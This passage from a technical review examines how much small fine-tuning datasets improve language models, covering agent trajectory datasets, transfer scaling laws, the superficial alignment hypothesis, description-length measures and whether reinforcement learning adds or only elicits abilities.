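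The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks such as building a chat program in stages, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A version with 106 billion parameters improved from 17.0% to 34.3%. Training the larger model instead on 10,000 coding-agent examples from another group raised its score to only 47.8%, and training it on 7,610 web-agent examples lowered its score to 36.7%.

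The 78 trajectories had a considerable advantage on this test because the students recorded them in the same command-line program that the team used for AgencyBench. The training and test tasks may also have overlapped, since the task in the paper's example query, a browser version of the board game Gomoku with increasingly strong computer opponents, closely matches one of the ten test tasks.

Gains elsewhere were much smaller. Excluding AgencyBench, the average of the seven other scores rose from 42.1% before training to 45.6% after it. The paper reports a large rise in its average over other benchmarks because that average includes AgencyBench. Without the command-line program, both models did better on the seven other scores, and the gap between them shrank to about one point. The demonstrations seem to have taught the model mainly how to do this kind of project with this set of tools.

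The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, selects parts of trajectories instead of whole ones. Its method, STITCH, has two stages. First, a simple statistical model uses features such as the number of lines changed, the share of commands that worked and the number of recoveries from errors to estimate whether a trajectory will succeed. The team discards trajectories with a low estimated chance of success.

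Next, a language model reads each remaining trajectory in pieces, along with a summary of the earlier pieces. Each command stays in the same piece as its output. The model divides each piece into subtasks and scores them from 1 to 10. The best segments go into the training set, even if the attempt as a whole was weak. The loss counts only tokens that the agent wrote and the filter marked as valuable.

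For Python, the team trained four models on 752 examples and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. It compared the results with those from rejection sampling, the usual method of keeping only successful attempts.

| Model | Parameters | Before | Rejection sampling | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
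| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

The smallest model improved most, partly because more of its commands ran and it more often finished and submitted its work. The gains for the two largest models are so small that they may not be real. MiniMax M2.5 already scores 75.8% on the public leaderboard without the extra training.

A large model can still gain a lot from a small dataset if the subject is new enough to it. On ArkTS, Huawei's language for phone apps, 924 examples raised the share of GLM-4.7's apps that compiled from 42.8% to 61.3%. The share whose screens also matched the request rose from 31.5% to 44.1%. In Python, the same model had gained less than two points.

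### How much is in one example?

The trajectories in *LIMI* average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000. Counting examples therefore makes the dataset look much smaller than it is.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens per example | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1's Python exercises | 880,000 | about 200 | 180 million |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | 78 | 42,400 | 3.3 million |
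| CodeArts team, Python | 752 | up to 81,920 | up to 62 million |

One of these trajectories is about as long as 200 of phi-1's exercises. Together, the 78 trajectories contain about 70% as much text as the 1,000 mathematics solutions. Each trajectory also shows many separate decisions, such as how to divide a task, which file to open and what to do after an error.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the set of 10,000 coding examples was 128 times larger than theirs, but the difference in text could be much smaller. If those 10,000 examples averaged 4,000 tokens, for instance, the larger set would hold only about 12 times as many tokens. Token counts can also understate the difference, since much of a trajectory can be command output, which the agent has to read but doesn't need to learn to write.

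### Does more data still help?

For agents, more data helps well beyond the first few hundred examples if it adds variety. The best evidence comes from *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 100 controlled experiments on how to build a large training set. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories raised its average score on seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. If every trajectory reached the 32,768-token limit used in the trial runs, the dataset would hold 3.3 billion tokens, about 1,000 times as many as the 78 trajectories in *LIMI*.

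On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 29.1% to 54.0%, a gain of 25 points. The smallest STITCH model gained 17 points, about two-thirds as much, from 752 examples, less than a hundredth as many. However, the two teams used different models and agent software.

The large dataset's advantage is clearer in other kinds of work. Raoof and colleagues did not use five of the seven tests during development. Two of those five cover medical and financial tasks, where scores rose from 6.8% to 47.8% and from 9.3% to 44.0%, respectively. Another Qwen3-32B model, trained on 18,000 examples, came close to theirs on SWE-bench Verified with 51.0% but averaged only 34.7% over all seven tests.

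Size alone wasn't enough, as a rival dataset of 264,000 examples gave an average of only 40.9%. When Raoof and colleagues enlarged their own dataset by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, scores stalled between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. They then had a language model rewrite the tasks from their smallest source, turning 997 problems into more than 21,000 differently worded ones. With the rewritten tasks, going from 31,600 to 100,000 examples added 7.7 points on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Rewriting had made no reliable difference at 10,000 examples, so a lack of variety seems to have limited scores only at larger dataset sizes.

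The choice of tasks mattered at least as much as their number. The team compared 95 task sources by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 trajectories from each. Depending on the source, the model solved between 0% and 32% of the SWE-bench sample. The choice of teacher mattered too. GPT-5.3-Codex did better on the tests than the other four teachers, but its trajectories produced the weakest student.

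A smaller set of demonstrations can also match a larger one if reinforcement learning follows. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 27.9% after fine-tuning on 10,000 trajectories and then reinforcement learning on 5,000 more examples, compared with 27.4% after fine-tuning on 100,000 trajectories. The model needed the demonstrations first, since reinforcement learning alone reduced the share of the SWE-bench sample it solved from 5.3% to 1.0%.

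Yu and colleagues describe similar findings in mathematics, where models taken early in supervised fine-tuning were often better starting points for reinforcement learning than models that had completed it. A small dataset may be most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, if it gets a model to succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts.

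## How much is a small dataset worth to a pretrained model?

The gains described so far depend on both the new data and what the model learned in pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the contribution of pretraining as the amount of extra Python a model without it would need to reach the same loss.

### Converting pretraining into data

The team trained models in three ways:

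- on Python alone, from scratch
- on English text (web pages, Wikipedia and books), then on Python
- on an equal mix of text and code in other languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript, then on Python.

The experiments varied both the number of parameters and the amount of Python data by a factor of about 10,000. Each run continued until the loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch needs more characters, D_E, to reach it. The difference, D_T = D_E − D_F, is the effective data transferred. In one of the team's examples, a model with 40 million parameters was pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. A model trained from scratch needed about 1,000 times as much Python to match it, so the pretraining was worth roughly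 300 million characters.

### The transfer law

When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The team fitted the other three values separately for each kind of pretraining. Only k and α differed, and β seems to depend on the model's design and the target material instead:

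| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For each model size, the team estimated how much Python would give 99% of the performance that unlimited Python would give. Data is "scarce" if it is at most a tenth of that amount, and the law applies within that range.

Take a model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on text, and 300,000 characters of Python. N^0.38 is about 2,630 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7, so

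D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 2,630 ≈ 480 million characters,

or about 1,600 times the size of the real dataset. The same calculation for a larger dataset and for the other kind of pretraining gives:

| Python used for fine-tuning | Transferred after text | Transferred after text and code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 480 million (1,600 times) | 1.9 billion (6,200 times) |
| 30 million characters | 1.1 billion (37 times) | 2.9 billion (96 times) |

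All four cases lie within the range of the experiments, though some are close to its edge. The fit runs from the smallest dataset, which had 100,000 tokens (about 300,000 characters), to datasets about 1,000 times larger. A billion parameters is near the largest model size tested. The multipliers are only rough. For the 40-million-parameter model above, the formula gives about 475, half of what the team read from their graph.

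The multiplier is largest for the smallest datasets. In the table, 100 times more Python raises the data transferred from text pretraining only 2.3 times, so each character of Python is worth much less. The multiplier also grows with model size. Ten times more parameters raise the transferred data 2.4 times, about as much as 100 times more Python would. Without pretraining, a larger model gains nothing once a small dataset has become the bottleneck, but pretrained models kept improving with size on the same small dataset.

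Pretraining on other programming languages helped, but less than Hernandez and colleagues had expected. In the table, the small dataset is worth about four times as much after this pretraining as after pretraining on text alone, and the larger dataset is worth about 2.6 times as much. They concluded that Python is much better training material for Python than other code is.

Later work on code suggests that mixing programming languages can help or hurt. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 training runs, found that languages with similar syntax help each other most. But *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that Python did slightly worse when mixed with most statically typed languages, which fix the type of each variable in advance. The amount of Python data may explain the difference, since code in other languages can partly replace Python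 when Python is scarce but helps less when it is plentiful.

### Why a smooth law can look like a jump

Under the transfer law, effective data rises steeply at first and then flattens, with no threshold at which ability suddenly appears. For the billion-parameter model pretrained on text, extending the formula down to a single character of Python gives about 50 million characters of effective data. The first 300,000 characters of Python raise this almost tenfold, to 480 million, while the next 29.7 million only slightly more than double it.

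If someone tests the model only before fine-tuning and after the first small dataset, the change between those two points looks like a jump. Scoring answers as either right or wrong can make it look even sharper. The starting value in this example is uncertain because it lies far below the smallest dataset in the experiments. Hernandez and colleagues made a similar estimate for GPT-3, that text pretraining alone gave it the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python, and called it speculative.

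Effective data also doesn't measure programming skill. Loss falls slowly as data grows, so 1,600 times more effective data brings far less than a 1,600-fold improvement. The loss in these experiments measured how well a model predicted ordinary Python from GitHub, not whether its programs passed tests. The curated problems for Codex-S and the exercises for phi-1 resembled the test problems much more closely than a random sample of GitHub does, so the law doesn't show how much they helped models solve the test problems. The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning or supervised training on example answers.

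The training settings are another source of error. The team had tuned them for training on text from scratch and tried only a few alternatives. On the smallest datasets, training ended during the warm-up, when the size of the parameter updates is still increasing.

### Did the text already contain Python?

Web pages often include program code, so the models pretrained on "text" had probably seen some Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger ones predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The text may have contained that much Python.

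To test whether stray Python in the pretraining data explained the effect, Hernandez and colleagues added a known amount of Python, another 0.3%. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount would have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, and the team concluded that most of the effect was transfer from text to Python.

This conclusion holds even on a less favourable reading of the numbers. The addition raised the effective amount from 0.3% to 1.35% of the text, so each added character was worth about 3.5 characters of from-scratch training. If stray Python was worth as much, it would need to make up only 0.09% of the text to explain the original result. Even then, Python would directly supply less than a third of the effective data. The rest would come from the surrounding text, which made that Python more useful.

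### When pretraining stops helping

Pretraining hurt small models when the Python dataset was large enough. Models with 1 million parameters did better from scratch than after pretraining once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some small pretrained models still did worse than models trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have brought them close to their best possible loss.

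Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the parameters seem to harden during pretraining and then adapt poorly to new data. They suggest that pretraining gives these models a bad starting point that is hard to recover from. Better training settings might fix this, and larger models might behave differently, but the team tested neither possibility.

The transfer law offers a simpler reason than ossification for why Codex ended up no better for starting from GPT-3. Codex had 12 billion parameters and 159 gigabytes of Python, or roughly 159 billion characters. For a model and dataset of that size, the formula for text gives about 13 billion characters of transferred data, only 8% of what Codex already had. This estimate is very rough, because both sizes are far outside the range of the experiments, but it suggests that pretraining had little left to add. That agrees with the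 explanation Chen and colleagues suggested. Ossification fits less well, because it would have left the pretrained model worse than one trained from scratch.

A similar crossover appears in much larger models trained on human languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared training a 2-billion-parameter model for a single language from scratch with starting from a model already trained on many languages. The pretrained model was better at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A dataset of a few million tokens is far smaller than that. Longpre and colleagues have no clear explanation for the crossover, and they note that it could move with a different starting model or one trained for longer.

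Too much pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning dataset is small. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied saved versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction training, however, the 3-trillion-token version did 2 to 3% worse on several tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version. They did not find this drop in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

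The cause seems to be that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile, which is almost the opposite of hardening. When Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of small models, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. In their experiments with Python, longer pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting general web text, but not at predicting Python. A model can therefore become more fragile without losing its ability to learn the new material.

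### The transfer gap

The law of 2021 leaves out the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, included it, using 15 saved versions of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned them on small samples of five datasets and fitted the loss with

L = (A · p^−a + G) · f^−b + E.

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data, since no text is perfectly predictable. As pretraining continues, A · p^−a shrinks towards zero and leaves G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. More pretraining on the same material can't remove this gap, and only fine-tuning data reduces its effect.

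| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Exponent b | Remaining loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Genome of a domestic cat | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 |

With unlimited pretraining and f at 1,000, the formula puts the loss on the mathematics papers about 0.11 above their remaining loss, and the loss on the invented biographies about 1.1 above theirs. The gap is larger for the biographies, as one would expect, because Pythia had already seen many similar mathematics papers but could not learn facts about people GPT-3.5 had invented from any amount of ordinary text.

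For the biographies, the pretraining term had fallen to about 0.05 by the last version of Pythia, while the gap was 2.57, so nearly all the remaining improvement would have to come from more biographies. When the gap is small, a little fine-tuning data is enough to get close to the best possible loss.

The estimated gap was smaller for the cat genome than for the emails, although Barnett expected a large one because DNA is nothing like English. He attributes this to the genome looking almost random to the model and having little structure to learn, as its high remaining loss suggests. Pretraining can't fall far short when there is little to learn. A small gap therefore doesn't always mean that two kinds of data are alike.

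These estimates come from one model and tiny samples, with f between 10 and 1,100, and none of the datasets is program code. Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps, but he did not test this. A smaller gap in larger models would be consistent with the Python experiments, where transfer increased with model size.

### Newer laws, and the effect of timing

Researchers have since applied the idea of effective data to other material. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied it to models that interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Pretraining reduced the amount of data needed on all six tasks, most of all when the task was close to the pretraining. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the idea to predict the loss in each domain after supervised fine-tuning, based partly on the data transferred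 from the other domains. But the numbers in such laws don't carry over between domains. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits a separate law to every domain of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text.

Researchers have not settled on one formula either. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a "rectified" law, which adds a fixed quantity for the data the model has in effect already learned. This law and the 2021 law make different predictions for very small datasets. Under the rectified law, a few examples should change little until they are no longer negligible compared with that fixed quantity. Under the 2021 law, the first examples bring the steepest gains.

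None of these formulas includes the training schedule, which can matter a great deal. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on 4 million tokens of code and up to 4 billion tokens of web text that contained almost no code. Their baseline was ordinary fine-tuning, which starts a new learning-rate schedule after pretraining. (The learning rate sets the size of the parameter updates.) They then tried a single schedule for both stages, keeping the rate high for most of training and decreasing it sharply near the end. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 9.92 times as much code to match the result.

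Hernandez and colleagues had expected such details to matter less than the amount of data. But if their law held for these models, a tenfold gain in effective data would otherwise require a model about 400 times larger. Developers who download a finished model usually can't use this schedule, though, because pretraining has already ended with a low learning rate.

They can instead mix some general text into the fine-tuning data. In the small models, this had the same effect as using 1.09 times as much code, or up to 1.87 times as much data in the other domains. When Kotha and Liang tried it on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama models, it raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

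A developer who controls pretraining can also add the special data during pretraining. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, mixed 300 million tokens of written music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on the same data. For music, the model matched the best loss from ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. The general text around the special data seems to reduce memorisation, so the model can train on that data many times before its loss on new examples starts to rise.

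Their law describes both the benefit and the eventual harm. For a given share of special data in the mix, the loss on new examples after T tokens of pretraining is

L(T) = A · T^−a + C + B · T^b.

The first two terms are the loss on the training examples, which keeps falling. The last term is the growing gap between that loss and the loss on new examples. Based on runs in which music made up at most 5% of the data, the law predicted that a 10% share would begin to do harm at around 70 billion tokens, and the actual run followed the prediction closely.

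Adding smaller datasets early in pretraining can hurt performance. Even at 0.1% of the training mix, a dataset of 3 million tokens is repeated 67 times over 200 billion tokens of pretraining. For music datasets of 3 million and 30 million tokens, the advantage of adding them early shrank as pretraining grew longer, and could turn into a loss. The 30-million-token set worked better when added only for the last 20 billion tokens, but the 3-million-token set still led to too much memorisation.

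These results, like the transfer law, concern loss. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition can improve accuracy even when it raises the loss, so a dataset that seems too small to repeat based on loss may still be worth repeating for accuracy.

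## Does a small dataset teach a new ability or bring out an old one?

Scores before and after fine-tuning can't show whether it taught a model a new ability or brought out an old one, because a model that can solve a problem but misreads the request fails just like one that can't solve it. The difference matters for safety. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has. Teaching the ability to a model that lacks it would take more information, and the amount would be easier to predict.

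### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that small datasets bring out abilities a model already has. Under its "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and the later training that turns it into an assistant only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

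"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts and answers totaling about 750,000 tokens. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote another 200. The prompts covered many subjects, while the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, and in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

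Two smaller experiments support the hypothesis. In the first, training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times more Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its answers, though better and more varied examples did. The second tested conversation, which LIMA's 1,000 training examples did not include. In six of ten test conversations, LIMA failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from nothing, so most of the skill must have come from pretraining.

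*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that, without any training, a carefully designed prompt with a few examples closes much of the gap between base models and fine-tuned assistants.

However, people and models that compare answers may be rewarding style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the LIMA examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing:

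| Test | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Questions that need several steps (SubQA) | 21% | 36% |

When GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of cases and the far more accurate model in 0.24%. A preference test can therefore miss the failures that would count against the hypothesis. The choice of examples may also matter less than it seems. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two model judges preferred models trained on the 1,000 longest answers from a standard dataset to models trained on more carefully selected examples, such as LIMA's.

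Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples, up to 10,000, for mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and task. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

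These results refute the idea that a few examples always bring out a model's best performance. They don't show that the later examples taught the model to reason, because a model that solves a problem one time in five can improve just by becoming more consistent. Another result from the same study suggests that fine-tuning brought out knowledge the model already had. The base model correctly answered 8% of direct questions about 100 news events from after its supposed knowledge cutoff. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions, it answered 32% correctly, although the fine-tuning data contained no newer information and so can't have supplied the extra answers.

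### How short can the instructions be?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer this criticism by making the target score part of the hypothesis. They ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches that score using the model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter. Nobody can compute this length, so any program that reaches the score gives only an upper limit on it.

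For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about a short paragraph of plain text) were enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. On their own, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The pretrained base model was essential. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, the best result found was 67.6% when starting from the pretrained model and 1.1% when starting from random parameters.

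Higher scores were much harder to reach. A 151-kilobyte program brought the 32-billion-parameter model to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This fits the finding that more examples keep helping. After the developers' later training, short programs were enough for strong scores, but that training had included the training sets of both GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which the team notes could partly explain the result.

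A short program doesn't always mean that an ability was already there, because program length doesn't measure computing time. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with no skill at Go and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, even though the rules and the learning algorithm fit in a short program. A short program is therefore better evidence of elicitation when training consists of a few worked examples than when a model learns from millions of its own attempts.

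### Measuring what a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much useful information a model takes from its training data during supervised fine-tuning. It is based on the model's loss on an answer, which, when calculated with base-2 logarithms, is the number of bits needed to send that answer to someone who has the same model. The more probable the answer is under the model, the fewer bits it needs.

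Suppose Alice and Bob have identical models and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer, encoded using the model's predictions. Both then train their models on it in the same way, so the second answer may take fewer bits. They repeat this for every answer, and Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trained on it.

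Some of those bits teach nothing general, since even a perfect model can't predict which of several good wordings an answer will use. To remove them, the measure subtracts what the final model would need for the same number of new examples. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the loss on example i, which has question x_i and answer y_i; θ_{i−1} is the parameters just before training on that example; n is the number of examples; and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four training examples are 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the final model's average loss on new examples is 2.5 bits, the EDL is 16 − 4 × 2.5 = 6 bits. With random answers, the EDL is about zero on average, because memorising them doesn't help to predict new ones.

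In elicitation, the first few examples can give the model almost all the information it needs. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose it has eight equally likely ways to respond, each giving a different answer. Encoding the first example's answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and that example shows which way is wanted. If the model then predicts every later answer perfectly, the EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow, so the average per example keeps falling.

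Teaching should look different if an ability has many separate parts. One of the paper's toy models has K concepts, and each training example shows one of them at random. An answer costs Δ extra bits the first time its concept appears and nothing extra after that. After n examples, the expected share of concepts not yet seen is (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K). The model has then paid Δ bits for each of K(1 − e^(−n/K)) concepts. On new examples, it would still pay Δ bits whenever an unseen concept came up. Subtracting that cost gives

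EDL ≈ Δ · [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and one extra bit for each:

| Examples | Concepts seen | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 63 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 83 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99 | 96 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |

The first ten examples take about 9.5 extra bits to encode, but ten new ones would still take about 9, so the model has learned very little that it can use on new examples. As training covers more of the concepts, each example contributes more, until most examples repeat what the model already knows. In this picture, EDL per example rises and then falls when the model is learning something new, but falls from the start when it already has the ability. Total EDL is also much larger in the first case.

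If every training answer starts with the same phrase, such as "The answer is", the model learns this format quickly, which can make the EDL per example fall early even when the task itself is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the actual answer.

Experiments with several model families showed both the teaching of new abilities and the elicitation of existing ones. In the most convincing test, first teaching the model a skill such as multiplication turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to tasks from arithmetic to science questions, found that a few bits of information from a single example could often produce a large part of a model's best performance.

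The measure depends on the training settings, so comparisons have to keep those fixed, and it doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. It measures how well a model predicts answers, but not how the model does so. Applying it to phi-1 would require the loss on each exercise before the model first trained on that exercise.

### How few parameters are enough?

Training only a few parameters is another way to limit what a model can learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions, recovered 95%.

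In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters of an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which then scored 91% on GSM8K. On harder tests, training a thousandth as many parameters as usual kept 90% of the improvement.

Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 26 bytes. They can't store a collection of mathematical methods, however much computing went into choosing them, so almost everything the trained model used must already have been in the original. Such a small number of trained parameters is better evidence of elicitation than a short program, because it also limits how much a long training run can add. AlphaZero's network had no such limit on what it could learn during training.

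Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same scores. A likely reason is that it also trains the model to reproduce the wording of the example solutions, most of which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Needing a larger update therefore doesn't prove that a dataset taught a new ability.

The size of the original model matters too. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 solutions from DeepSeek R1 brought out much of the reasoning ability of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out solutions improved. The smaller models should have gained more if the solutions alone had taught the reasoning.

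### Does reinforcement learning only reveal what is there?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained with verifiable rewards on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when each had 128 attempts.

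For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises that chance to 90% for 80 of them and lowers it to zero for the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 72%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 80%. The model is now far more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. But training on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

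One objection is that with enough attempts, a base model can get a math problem right through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning correct as well. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on some mathematics tests, even with many attempts. Lucky guesses explain less of the result in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

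Longer training can also change the outcome. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The model learned to solve some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the starting model was weak, but grew little or shrank on some tests where the starting model was already strong. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but the training was far longer and the problems far more varied than with a small dataset. The starting model had also trained on solutions from DeepSeek R1.

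*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how little the rewards sometimes need to teach. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them useless as a guide to the right answer, and measured the gain on MATH500:

| What the reward was based on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
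| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Format alone | 13.8 |

Before training, this model wrote Python as part of its reasoning in 65% of its solutions, though it couldn't run the code. After training, the share was above 90%, even with the useless rewards. Since the model tended to do better when it reasoned in code, doing so more often raised its score.

Random rewards can have this effect because GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, which tends to favour tokens that were already likely. Without the limit, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the same useful habit, generally gained little or nothing from random or incorrect rewards. Test problems in Qwen's pretraining data are another possible explanation for its gains.

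The model that Wang and colleagues trained on a single problem was also from the Qwen mathematics family. Since random rewards could produce much of the same gain in a closely related model, the large gain from training on one problem is poor evidence that the model learned new mathematics from it.

### Where small datasets fail

If a small dataset mostly brings out existing abilities, fine-tuning on one should work poorly when the model lacks the relevant ability. CuTeDSL, a Python-based language from Nvidia for programming graphics processors, seems to offer a clear test. In *Evolutionary Context Search for Automated Skill Acquisition*, Sun, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) turned CuTeDSL's documentation into 117 examples, averaging about 16,000 tokens, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them with an adapter. The resulting models scored zero at all five learning rates they tried.

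But the training updates became extremely unstable, and by the third pass the calculations were producing undefined values. The loss stayed around 5.89, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.3% for the correct token. The experiment therefore can't show whether 117 examples were too few or whether better training would have worked.

The documentation did contain enough information to help other models. When Sun and colleagues searched for useful combinations of documents and put them in the prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Flash improved from 30.6% to 46.1% on CuTeDSL problems. The same documents raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 3.1% to 22.3%. One example in the documents used the language's exponential function, `cute.math.exp2`, and DeepSeek correctly inferred that the arctangent was `cute.math.atan`. A prompt can therefore supply a missing fact that a model combines with skills it already has.

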